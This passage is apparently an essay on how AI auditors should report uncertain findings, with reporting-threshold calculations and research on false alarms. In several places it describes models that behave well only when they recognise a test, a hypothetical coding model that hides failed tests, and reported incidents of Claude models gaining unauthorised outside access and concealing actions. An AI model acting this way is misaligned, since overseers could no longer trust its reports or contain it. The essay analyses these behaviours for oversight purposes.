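Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, and that a misaligned model would behave well whenever it recognised a test but misbehave in 5% of other runs. An auditor runs 100 tests and sees no misbehaviour. If the model failed to recognise 20 of them, a misaligned model would have had only a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of this clean result, and the reader's estimate should fall from 10% to about 4%. If it failed to recognise only two, the estimate should fall only to about 9%. A model may recognise a test without saying so, so the number of runs in which it doesn't mention being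 tested is only an upper limit on the number of tests it failed to recognise. But Apollo's summary gives neither the number of runs nor the share in which the model mentioned being tested, so readers cannot make even this rough calculation.

The UK AI Security Institute faced the same difficulty with the same model and chose differently. It had three working days to test whether an early version of the model would sabotage AI safety research, and it found no sabotage. The model mentioned evaluation in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11% for Claude Opus 4.5. Yet when the institute showed the model pairs of conversations and asked which was a test, the model chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor. The model also refused 26% of safety research tasks, down from 60%.

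The institute then acknowledged that the model might behave differently in tests, or sabotage research so rarely that three days of testing would miss it. Readers could use the comparison of refusals while giving little weight to the absence of sabotage. They could not tell why Apollo had seen many remarks about testing and the institute had seen few. Different scenarios could explain the difference, but Apollo's summary did not describe the ones it used.

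Apollo's disclaimer was also easy to miss. Anthropic printed the summary in full, but on page 119. The abstract describes Claude Opus 4.6 as "a well-aligned model" and does not mention that an outside tester had reached no conclusion. A customer who heard only that Apollo had tested the model before release could easily assume it had passed.

### What should accompany a disclaimer

Accountants have rules to prevent a disclaimer from hiding what the auditor knows. Under ISA 705, an auditor who disclaims an opinion must give the reasons and describe any other problem that would have led to a modified opinion. The auditor must normally leave out the usual discussion of the most difficult parts of the audit, because it might make the accounts seem more credible than the evidence allows.

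AI auditors should adopt the duty to report known problems, but they have less reason to limit other details. Their readers often have to decide whether to use a model before anyone can reach a firm conclusion, and partial evidence can help. The counts should cover good and bad behaviour alike. For the imaginary coding model, a disclaimer could read as follows:

> We give no opinion on whether this model reports failed tests honestly, and it has not passed our audit. In 160 of our 200 runs, it wrote that it might be under evaluation, and we do not know whether it detected the evaluation in the other 40. It left a failed test out of its report in two of the 160 runs and in none of the 40. The developer gave us all the access we requested. We could probably settle the question in six weeks by replaying real users' sessions.

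The statement about access lets readers distinguish a hard scientific problem from an uncooperative developer. The last sentence should also appear wherever the developer mentions the audit, including in the abstract of a system card. An auditor cannot control a summary that somebody else writes, so it could make this a condition of its contract.

### Whether release should wait

If an auditor disclaims an opinion on a listed US company's accounts, those accounts do not meet the Securities and Exchange Commission's filing requirements, so the company has to resolve the problem. Frontier developers face no comparable rule. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 without an opinion from Apollo and published its own report on the model's sabotage risk shortly afterwards, on 10 February. METR's *Updates* dates METR's review of that report to 12 March, about five weeks after the model went on sale.

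In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi thought that Anthropic was right to release the model but that its process was "breaking down" and might not give the right answer for a later model. Anthropic's tests were also becoming less informative. Claude Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the benchmark scores below which Anthropic could easily rule out the need for stricter safeguards against risks from automated AI research, so the company relied mainly on qualitative impressions of the model and a staff survey.

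Making every release wait would give developers a strong reason to provide access early and help auditors finish. It would also let auditors delay a product because their own methods were inadequate. Since developers have no legal duty to commission an audit, some might stop inviting auditors, and auditors who wanted more work might give weak approvals to avoid delays. Nobody knows how to rule out evaluation awareness completely, so a rule that required certainty could delay some models indefinitely.

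A delay is worthwhile if further tests are likely enough to reveal a fault that would do more harm than the delay. Suppose there is a 4% chance that a model has a serious fault and a 50% chance that another month of testing would find it. The extra month has a 2% chance of preventing the harm, so the harm would have to be more than 50 times as bad as the delay to justify waiting. Uncertainty about whether a model flatters its users would rarely justify a month's delay, but uncertainty about whether it could help someone make a biological weapon might.

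Developers also have options between full release and no release. While the auditor runs the missing experiment, they could give the model to a small group of customers, withhold its most dangerous abilities or monitor it more closely. These precautions should apply inside the company too, where engineers may already be using the model.

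## How likely a concern must be before it is reported

Whether to delay a release depends on how likely a fault is and how much harm it would do, weighed against the drawbacks of waiting. An auditor has to make a similar calculation when deciding whether to mention an unresolved concern. A few thousand transcripts contain more oddities than anyone would read about, so no auditor can report them all. Every auditor therefore has a reporting threshold, even if it has never written one down.

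### The basic calculation

Let p be the probability that a concern is real, and L the harm that would follow if it were real and nobody acted. A report would avert only a share of that harm, e, because the developer may respond late or not at all. C is the cost of a false alarm to the developer and the auditor. A report saves eL if the concern is real and costs C if it is not, so on average reporting does more good than harm when

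p × eL > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (C + eL).

Only the relative sizes of C and L matter, so C can be set to 1. If a report would avert 30% of the harm, and the harm is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 30), or about 3%. If the harm is 10 times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. Among concerns that barely meet the 3% threshold, there are about 30 false alarms for every real problem.

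The invented concern about failed software tests, which its auditor thought 20% to 45% likely, easily passes the 3% threshold. Whether it passes the 25% threshold depends on the auditor's best single estimate within that range. Low confidence in the estimate doesn't change the threshold, but it makes another test more valuable because the result is more likely to move the estimate across the threshold.

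The formula also gives a reason to use different thresholds for different readers. If a false alarm does a tenth as much damage when only the developer hears it, and the developer would respond just as well to a private report, the threshold for a harm of 10 falls from 25% to 3%. A concern that is 10% likely should then go to the developer but not to the public.

A caveat lowers the threshold only if it reduces the damage from a false alarm (C) by a larger proportion than it reduces the response to a real problem (e), because the threshold depends on the ratio of C to e. A caveat that halves both leaves the threshold unchanged. For a harm of 10, a caveat that cut C to a fifth and e to a half of their original values would lower the threshold from 25% to about 12%.

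Nobody has good estimates of L, e and C for AI audits, and for catastrophic risks people disagree about L by orders of magnitude. If L is 10,000, the threshold is about 0.03%, far below what an auditor could estimate from a few hundred runs. The formula is little help for such risks, because almost any suspicion would qualify, and readers of a report that listed every suspicion would have less attention for each.

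### The cost of repeated false alarms

The calculation so far treats each concern separately, but readers remember earlier warnings. If each false alarm cuts e by 5% of its current value, 38 false alarms reduce e from 0.3 to about 0.043, and the threshold for a harm of 100 rises from 3% to about 19%. The 5% is an assumption, and the result is very sensitive to it.

| Fall in e after each false alarm | e after 38 false alarms | Threshold for a harm of 100 |
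|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 3% |
| 1% | 0.20 | 5% |
| 5% | 0.043 | 19% |
| 10% | 0.0055 | 65% |

Much of the disagreement between people who would publish only well-supported findings and people who would publish more is about which row of this table is closest to the truth. Experiments on how people respond to false alarms provide evidence on this question.

An auditor should raise its threshold before its credibility falls. Suppose it expects to find one real problem with a harm of 100 in the next few years, and reporting that problem would be worth 30. A false alarm today that cuts e by 5% reduces this value by 1.5, which brings the total harm of the false alarm to 2.5. The threshold for a harm of 100 is then 2.5/32.5, or about 8%. An auditor that expects ten such problems should use about 35%, because it has more future influence to lose.

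Two considerations favor a lower threshold. An auditor also loses credibility if a concern proves real and the public learns that the auditor knew and kept quiet. If that loss is set at 10, the threshold falls from 8% to about 6%. Readers may also forgive a false alarm if the auditor gave its probability. Of ten unrelated concerns that an auditor calls 10% likely, about nine should turn out to be false, and a reader who understands this has no reason to trust the auditor less because of them. How many readers would reason this way is another empirical question.

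### Concerns that are too weak on their own

Even with a sensible threshold, a danger can go unreported if each auditor applies the threshold alone. For example, three auditors might test the same model for a fault that each initially thinks is 5% likely (odds of 1 to 19). Each looks for a different sign that is three times as likely to appear if the fault is real, and all three find their sign.

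One sign raises the odds to 3 to 19, or about 14%, so an auditor with a 25% threshold would not report it, and neither would the other two auditors. The regulator who compares leads from several companies would then receive none of the three signs. If the signs are independent, together they raise the odds to 27 to 19, or about 59%, which is more than twice the threshold.

The threshold for passing a concern to a shared, confidential pool should therefore be much lower than the threshold for publishing it. Within one audit, a team can also miss a pattern by dismissing odd transcripts one at a time, so it should consider together any signs that may point to the same fault before it decides whether to report.

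Pooling is less useful when auditors share a test. Suppose now that all three use the same test, and that its sign normally appears in 60% of audits of faulty models and 20% of audits of sound ones. There is also a small chance that a defect in the test makes the sign appear every time. The table shows the probability that the model is faulty once all three auditors have seen the sign.

| Chance that the shared test is defective | Probability that the model is faulty |
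|---|---|
| None | 59% |
| 1% | 40% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 10% | 13% |

A 5% chance that the test is defective is enough to bring the pooled estimate below the 25% threshold. Three independent false signs have a probability of only 0.2³, or 0.8%, so when all three auditors report the same thing about a sound model, a defective test is the more likely explanation.

Besides sharing test code, auditors may read the same papers, hire from the same small group of people or start looking for a sign because a colleague at another organisation mentioned it. For each entry in a pool, auditors should therefore name the test and scenarios and explain what prompted them to look. An auditor checking a colleague's suspicion would usually add more by building a different test than by repeating the original.

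### Who should set the threshold

Tests of a model can help an auditor estimate p, but they cannot show how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed danger. Philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether experts should make this kind of judgement.

Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot avoid making value judgments. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner would require much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal amount of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. An auditor that leaves out a concern makes the same kind of decision. Even if it says it only followed the evidence, it has used values for L and C without stating them.

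Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists can report the probabilities of hypotheses, without accepting or rejecting them, and leave the decisions to others. He pointed out that no single standard would suit everyone, since people should demand more certainty about a batch of polio vaccine for children than about the same batch for animals.

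Customers of an AI developer differ in the same way. Suppose a bank and a hobbyist use the same coding model. If a suspected fault is real, hidden failures would cause harm of 50 to the bank and 2 to the hobbyist. Either could avert 90% of that harm by checking the model's test logs, which costs 1 whether or not the fault is real. The bank should therefore check if the probability of the fault is above about 2%, and the hobbyist only if it is above about 56%. If the auditor publishes an estimate of 10%, both can make the right choice. If it publishes only concerns above 25%, the bank will not know that it should check.

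Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has accepted the hypothesis that 10% is the right figure. Jeffrey's defenders can answer that holding a degree of belief does not require a separate decision to accept it. The more serious difficulty for auditors is practical. Someone still has to choose which concerns to publish probabilities for, because a report listing 400 concerns would be unreadable. Auditors therefore still need a threshold for reporting a concern, though Jeffrey's approach lets them set it much lower.

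In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas argued that such judgements arise long before anyone reaches a conclusion. In one of her examples, pathologists examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and disagreed about which growths were tumours. Counting borderline growths as tumours raises the risk that regulators will be too strict, and leaving them out raises the risk that they will be too lax.

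Auditors have to classify borderline transcripts too. If three of the nine omissions in the invented entry's unchecked runs were borderline, the difference between its two sets of runs would be six percentage points with those cases counted and three without them. Any probability the auditor derives from the runs depends on this choice, and readers can't work out the alternative unless the auditor publishes both counts. METR similarly gave three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, each based on a different way of counting cheating.

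Gregor Betz defended the separation of facts from values in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013). He argued that experts can hedge a claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt, and pointed to the IPCC's way of reporting uncertainty. An auditor who cannot say that a model hides failed tests can say that the evidence does not rule it out, and that statement is very unlikely to be wrong. But it may also be of little use, because "the model may hide failed tests" is true of almost any coding model. An estimate such as "we think the chance is between 20% and 45%" distinguishes this model from many others, although the range could be wrong.

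Jeffrey and Betz are persuasive about decisions that readers can make for themselves, such as whether to check a log, but Rudner and Douglas are more persuasive about decisions that readers never see. An auditor can respect both arguments by publishing probabilities for the concerns it includes, its threshold for including them, and its rules for classifying doubtful cases.

The auditor should not choose that threshold alone, because a false alarm damages the auditor directly, while the harm from a missed danger falls mostly on other people. An auditor who counted only a tenth of that harm would treat a harm of 100 as 10 and use a threshold of 25% instead of 3%. The developer has even more reason to prefer a high threshold. An auditor whose staff and funders worry mainly about catastrophe might make the opposite mistake and give false alarms almost no weight. A regulator or standards body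 could reduce both biases by setting default values for L and C, leaving the auditor to estimate p. Until then, the auditor and developer could write a threshold into their contract before testing begins.

The timing matters because people are tempted to reconsider a threshold once they know what result it would produce. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes revised thresholds for automated AI research and new biological or chemical weapons. Zvi expects that if a model crossed such a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He would prefer companies to honour their thresholds even then, since that is the point of committing in advance. These thresholds concern what a model can do, but an auditor who has already seen an awkward finding could just as easily persuade itself that its reporting threshold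 should have been higher.

### Uncertainty in a headline rating

Some companies summarise a whole risk assessment in one or two words, which may hide doubts that affected the rating. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". By April it had rated the risk as very low but higher than for previous models. It had seen misaligned actions in pursuit of difficult tasks and, in rare cases, active concealment by earlier versions of the model. In August it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low".

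Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. According to Zvi's more general account, Anthropic thought its individual claims supported a rating of "very low" but chose "low" in "an abundance of caution" because its uncertainty had increased. The two explanations are compatible, since the incidents gave Anthropic a reason to be less sure of its own checks.

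Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during tests of hacking skills that should have had no internet access. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, it discovered a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity.

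Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident in September, after publishing the new rating. But the first three had already gone unnoticed for months, and the case for a low rating depends partly on Anthropic's ability to notice misbehaviour. Zvi raised this objection when he asked whether the company could be sure it would notice a model behaving badly.

The first of the *Risk Report*'s eight main claims about misalignment is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to evade oversight without detection. According to Zvi, Anthropic accepts that many of the other claims would fail if this one were false. The claims therefore have the same weakness as three audits that rely on the same test.

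A calculation with made-up numbers shows why such doubt should affect the rating. Suppose the chance of serious harm is 0.1% if the models lack covert capabilities and 5% if they have them. Someone who is 95% sure that the models lack them should put the overall risk at about 0.35%. If a failed search reduces that confidence to 80%, the estimate rises to about 1.1%, roughly three times as high, although nobody has seen the models behave any worse. On these numbers, it is correct to raise the rating because of uncertainty, and "an abundance of caution" understates the reason for doing so.

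Zvi agreed with the "low" rating but noticed a problem with the explanation. One of Anthropic's eight claims is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as a planted backdoor, is low. The total risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts, so the overall rating could not have been "very low", even without allowing for general uncertainty.

Someone who knows only that the rating went from "very low" to "low" cannot tell whether Anthropic thinks its models behave worse or trusts its own checks less. The remedy would be to change training in the first case and to improve monitoring in the second. Anthropic could have given the reason in one sentence: "Our evidence about the models points to a very low risk, but we rate it low because we are less sure that we would notice misbehaviour."

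METR's review of this part of the report could do little to reduce the uncertainty. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could check whether the argument was coherent, but could not search the transcripts for incidents that Anthropic had missed. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but removed nothing. METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments, and none to its conclusions. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summarises METR as questioning the risk report's methodology while affirming that the risk was low.

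METR had much more access for its later review of the section on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees in its opening sentence that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but adds that they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by that date. This is better than a single rating because a journalist who quotes the sentence will include the doubt. It also shows that a model can cross an early warning threshold while the risk is still low, which a single rating can obscure. However, "plausible" is vague and could mean 20% to one reader and 60% to another.

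### "Cannot rule out"

On 7 August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's safety framework. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. It classified the model as Critical on 1 September and began a limited release two days later.

Taken literally, "cannot rule out" means only that the probability is above zero. An auditor could say this about almost any danger, because even 1,000 clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of about 0.3%. The phrase becomes informative once the auditor states the probability below which a concern counts as ruled out. If that cut-off is 1%, the concern could still be anywhere from slightly more than 1% likely to nearly certain.

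The words are more useful as a rule for action, under which a company treats a danger as real until its tests rule it out. In the formula, this is a very low threshold, which makes sense when the possible harm is large and the precaution causes little disruption. Pausing some internal work for a few weeks is fairly minor compared with cancelling a model. OpenAI reached a firmer conclusion within a month, but this doesn't show that its earlier wording was well judged, because it had given no probability to check and this was only one case.

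Anthropic's "low" indicates roughly how large the risk is, but not how much of the rating comes from doubt. OpenAI's phrase makes the doubt clear but doesn't indicate the probability. An auditor with an unresolved concern about a model's hacking ability could report both the probability and the doubt: "We think there is a 10% to 30% chance that this model has crossed the threshold, and we report any such chance above 3%. We could not test the model against well-defended systems."

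## How readers respond to uncertain warnings and false alarms

An auditor who gives a concern a 10% to 30% chance of being real needs readers to take that probability seriously and to keep listening if the concern turns out to be false. If warnings lose their influence easily, the auditor should use a higher reporting threshold. Psychologists and disaster researchers have studied these reactions for decades, using examples such as unemployment figures, climate reports and tornado warnings.

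### Whether stating uncertainty costs trust

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. The control group for unemployment read only that an official report had estimated the number of unemployed people at 1,484,000. Another group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. The remaining group saw no range, but read that there was some uncertainty and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

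*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The 10,519 participants read that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care. Some also saw a range of 10% to 34%, and others saw a vague sentence like the one about unemployment. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much each addition changed trust compared with the control group.

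| | Four experiments by van der Bles and colleagues | Twelve-country study by Kerr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number after seeing a range | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Trust in the number after a vague sentence | −0.55 | −0.19 |
| Trust in the source after seeing a range | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| Trust in the source after a vague sentence | −0.21 | −0.09 |

If the vague sentence had no effect, a randomly chosen reader who saw it would report more trust in the number than a randomly chosen reader from the control group half the time. With an effect of −0.55, this happens about 35% of the time, and with −0.15, about 46%.

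Some loss of trust in the number is reasonable, because people should rely less on an estimate once they learn it is uncertain. Auditors have more reason to worry about trust in the source, because it affects how readers treat their next report, but ranges had almost no effect on that trust.

The result also held outside the laboratory. In October 2019, van der Bles and colleagues tested three versions of a live BBC News article on unemployment, and 1,531 readers answered their questions. Readers who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure was less certain than readers who saw only 3.9%, but trusted the number and the statisticians about as much. Adding only the word "estimated" did not clearly change how certain readers thought the figure was. An auditor who writes "an estimated 20% chance" therefore probably conveys little doubt about that number.

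Another of the experiments compared eight ways of reporting a fall in unemployment. Trust in the figures did not drop significantly when readers saw the best estimate with a range, but it dropped by about a third of a standard deviation when they saw the range alone. An auditor should therefore write "about 20% (range 10% to 30%)" rather than "10% to 30%".

Readers paid little attention to the width of a range. Van der Bles and colleagues showed one group a range four times as wide as the range they showed another, and the two groups thought the number was about equally uncertain. Without other context, readers may have had no way to tell whether a range was wide. An auditor who reports a range of 5% to 60% should therefore also say that they know very little about the probability.

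Some readers can also react badly to a range even when readers on average do not. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, reports that across several studies, 25% to 49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. Kerr and colleagues mention a COVID-19 study in which people who saw a range for future deaths expressed less trust in scientists in general. Their own follow-up with 2,309 people in the UK found no such loss of trust, whether the range applied to current or future deaths.

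AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* of the 2020 experiments concludes that "numerically expressing uncertainty when talking to the public is fine." That seems right for a measured quantity such as a failure rate. But the experiments tested direct uncertainty, which is doubt about a number itself and can be expressed as a confidence interval, such as 2% to 8% for hidden test failures. Auditors often have indirect uncertainty, which is doubt about the quality of the evidence behind the number, for example because the model may have recognised the test. Van der Bles and colleagues left reactions to indirect uncertainty for future research, so their results support printing the interval but reveal little about how readers would react to a warning that the model may have recognised the test.

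### How readers interpret probability words

Readers tend to take probability words as closer to 50% than the writer intended. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) tested how laypeople interpret the IPCC's probability words, using 25 samples from 24 countries and 17 languages. In one sentence, heatwaves and heavy rain were "very likely" to become more frequent. The IPCC uses this phrase for probabilities above 90%, but the great majority of participants took it to mean around 70%, according to Fordham Now, the news site of Budescu's university.

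Readers tend to take "very likely" to mean a lower probability than the auditor intends, which could change what they do. Suppose a hospital would stop using a model if the chance of a serious fault exceeded 80%. If the auditor believes the chance is 95% but writes only "very likely", a typical reader at the hospital will take this to mean 70% and keep using the model. Readers also tend to take "very unlikely" to mean a higher probability than the auditor intends, so a weak concern may alarm them more than it should. In American samples, interpretations also varied with people's politics and their views on climate change.

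Printing the numbers beside the words helped considerably and, for the most extreme words, doubled the share of participants whose interpretation matched the IPCC's. However, only a small minority understood "very likely" correctly without the numbers. If that minority was one reader in five, doubling it would still leave three in five mistaken.

Budescu (2016) later advised the IPCC to let its authors print a narrower range than the standard one when they have good evidence. For example, they could write "likely (65%–75%)" even if the word usually covers 60% to 85%. An AI auditor could do the same. In the invented example of a concern about failed software tests, the auditor gave the full 20% to 45% range that US intelligence analysts attach to "unlikely". After further tests, the auditor could keep the word and print 25% to 35% beside it.

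### Whether false alarms make people ignore warnings

The cry wolf effect is the idea that people stop listening to warnings after false alarms. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested it in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* with a game about icy roads. LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), describes the experiment in detail. In the game, 388 participants recruited from psychology courses managed a road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 of virtual money, and leaving them unsalted on a night when they froze cost $5,000, so the best strategy was to salt whenever the chance of a freeze was at least 20%.

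A computer advised most participants on whether to salt. LeClerc varied how high the chance of a freeze had to be before the computer recommended salting, which changed the number of false alarms. Temperatures fell to freezing on 18 of the 60 nights in every version. The results are for the 354 people he kept in the analysis, not counting a control group that received no advice.

| Chance of a freeze at which the computer advised salting | Warnings | False alarms | Freezes with no warning | Average trust in the forecasts (1 to 6) | Compliance score |
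|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1.00 means that participants acted in line with the advice no more often than people who never received it. Trust rose as false alarms became rarer, but compliance rose and then fell. At the 40% threshold, the computer missed 11 of the 18 freezes, and participants may have learned that the absence of a warning was not a reason to leave the roads unsalted. If an auditor reports only its strongest suspicions, readers could likewise learn not to be reassured when it reports nothing.

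These figures give a rough estimate of how fast warnings lose influence, if we use trust as a measure of a reader's willingness to respond. Trust was 1.76 points above the bottom of the scale in the group with eight false alarms and 1.33 points above it in the group with 38, a fall of about 0.9% for each extra false alarm. This is much closer to the 1% than to the 5% in the earlier table of reporting thresholds, so the experiment supports the milder assumption, at least for weather. But the groups also differed in how many freezes the computer missed, and a trust rating is only a rough guide to what someone will do.

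LeClerc then compared two ways to make the 20% advice more persuasive. Raising the threshold to 30%, which lowered the false-alarm rate from 64% to 60%, had no significant effect on trust, compliance or decision quality. This is weak evidence that the change did nothing, because the comparison involved only 73 people and had less than a one-in-four chance of detecting a difference in trust as large as the one LeClerc observed.

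Telling participants the probability of a freeze worked better. It raised compliance with the 20% advice from 1.11 to 1.20 and reduced the average expected cost per night from $1,050 to $991. Perfect decisions would have cost $920, so giving the probability removed about 45% of the avoidable cost. Trust also rose, from 2.42 to 2.83, though that difference could plausibly be due to chance.

But a probability can also discourage people from taking precautions they should take. In earlier versions of the game, participants should have salted whenever the chance of a freeze was above about 17%. When it was between 17% and 23%, people who saw the probability salted less often than people who saw only a temperature forecast. They may have thought a one-in-five chance was too low to act on. An unresolved concern about an AI model may pose the same problem, because the harm may be unlikely but severe.

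One remedy is to compare the risk with a familiar baseline. LeClerc gives the example of smoking. By one estimate, a smoker's risk of lung cancer is about 1.25%, which may sound small but is nearly six times a non-smoker's. However, he notes that relative risks can make people too cautious. An auditor could reduce that danger by giving both absolute risks, for example by writing that a fault has a 6% chance of being present, compared with 1% in the previous model.

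### Tornado warnings in practice

About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used regression to analyze US tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004. They found that, other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%.

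They also estimated that false alarms and the length of advance warning had effects of about the same size on casualties, so the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties simply by detecting more tornadoes while issuing more false alarms, or by issuing fewer false alarms while missing more tornadoes. But the data record who was hurt, not who ignored a warning, so something else about areas with many false alarms might explain the link between false alarms and casualties.

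In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) looked at behaviour more directly by surveying 804 people in counties that had received tornado warnings, within a month of each event. People in counties with higher false-alarm rates were less likely to have taken protective action. But the actual rate did not predict people's estimates of that rate, so it is unclear how false alarms would have influenced their behaviour. Trainor and colleagues note that much earlier research, including studies of hurricanes and floods, had found no cry wolf effect.

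The later surveys in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) also showed no cry-wolf effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto questioned 4,162 people in 12 southeastern states in 2016 and compared their answers with five years of local warning records. On average, about 87% of the warnings in respondents' counties had been false, but respondents put the figure at 39%. The true rate did not predict whether respondents reported acting on a warning.

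We can estimate from Lim and colleagues' reported results how large an effect they could have missed. When a county's false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher (about 14 percentage points), the odds of taking action could have been anywhere from 8% lower to 24% higher. So the surveys are consistent with a small cry wolf effect, but not with a large one among the people who answered.

Respondents who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to report having acted on tornado warnings. One possible reason is that people who took shelter during a false alarm remember it. When Lim and colleagues asked how a false alarm would affect them, 58% said they would be more likely to follow future warnings, while 38% said they would second-guess them. People also reported feeling relieved and grateful when a tornado did not come.

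The surveys may miss the people who matter most, because deaths can rise if even a small minority stops responding, and nobody can survey the people who died. This could explain why the surveys' results differ from those of Simmons and Sutter, though nobody has shown that it does. Lim and colleagues also describe research by Ripberger and others in which both false alarms and missed tornadoes reduced trust in the Weather Service. This supports the earlier assumption that staying silent can also damage an auditor's credibility.

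The public may also define a false alarm differently from forecasters. Some people in the survey by Trainor and colleagues counted a warning as false if the tornado missed their own property, and others thought the term meant that a siren had gone off by accident. Outsiders may similarly conclude that an AI auditor's warning was false if the developer fixes the fault because of it and no harm follows. An auditor can counter this by publishing what the developer changed.

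### False reassurance before the L'Aquila earthquake

Fear of false alarms can lead officials to reassure people too much, as happened in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009. The surrounding region had felt small tremors for months. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, had been predicting earthquakes from radon gas measurements, and in late March he caused alarm by predicting an earthquake in the nearby town of Sulmona that did not happen. Italy's Civil Protection Department had its commission on major risks meet in L'Aquila on 31 March, partly to calm the public.

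According to the minutes, the scientists considered a large earthquake unlikely but said they could not rule one out. Residents heard a much more comforting message. In a television interview recorded before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, said the scientific community had assured him there was no danger because the tremors were steadily releasing energy. Seismologists do not accept this reasoning, since a series of small tremors temporarily raises the chance of a large earthquake, though it usually remains low. When the interviewer suggested that people should relax with a glass of wine, De Bernardinis agreed.

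An earthquake of magnitude 6.3 struck on 6 April and killed more than 300 people. Relatives of some of the dead said their families usually spent the night outdoors after a strong tremor, but had stayed inside because of the official reassurance. In October 2012, a court found De Bernardinis and six experts from the meeting guilty of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. In 2014, an appeal court acquitted the six experts and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in November 2015.

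The courts eventually cleared the six experts and upheld only the conviction of the official who had publicly reassured residents. That outcome doesn't fit well with many people's description of the original trial as punishment for failing to predict an earthquake. Publishing the scientists' exact words might not have saved lives, because "Unlikely, but we cannot rule it out" might also have reassured people, especially after months of tremors that did no serious damage. It would have been more useful to say that the chance of a large earthquake was still small but higher than usual, and that anyone in a fragile building might prefer to sleep elsewhere after a strong tremor.

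### How far the results apply to AI audits

None of the experiments described here tested how people respond to findings about AI, and their participants were mostly students or members of the public. A developer's safety team can read the transcripts and repeat the test, so it should depend less on its general trust in the auditor. Vague wording and past false alarms may therefore matter less to it. The experiments are a better guide to how customers and journalists will respond, since neither group can check the evidence.

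Expert readers don't always want more detail about uncertainty. LeClerc quotes Major General Michael Walsh of the US Army Corps of Engineers, who told atmospheric scientists in 2013 that dozens of models of a storm's path did not help him. "We need less data and more decision-level information," he said. An official deciding whether to restrict a model may feel the same about a page of confidence intervals. In the road-salting game, people did better with advice and a probability than with advice alone, and an auditor could give officials both.

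Rare events are harder to study. Participants in the game had 60 nights to judge the computer, and they learned the next morning whether each warning had been right. An auditor may issue only a few serious warnings a year and wait years to learn whether they were justified. Its credibility may decline more slowly because few warnings are clearly refuted. But readers also can't easily check whether about one in ten of the concerns it rates as 10% likely turn out to be real, and a single well-publicised mistake could shape their view of the auditor.

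The low thresholds that make sense for catastrophic harms also lie outside the range that LeClerc tested. An auditor reporting concerns that are only 3% likely should expect about 97% of them to be false alarms, compared with 68% in the worst of his four groups, which already had the lowest trust and made the worst decisions. The counties in the surveys by Lim and colleagues came closer, at 87%, but their residents greatly underestimated the rate, whereas a developer's staff would probably notice how many of an auditor's warnings were false.

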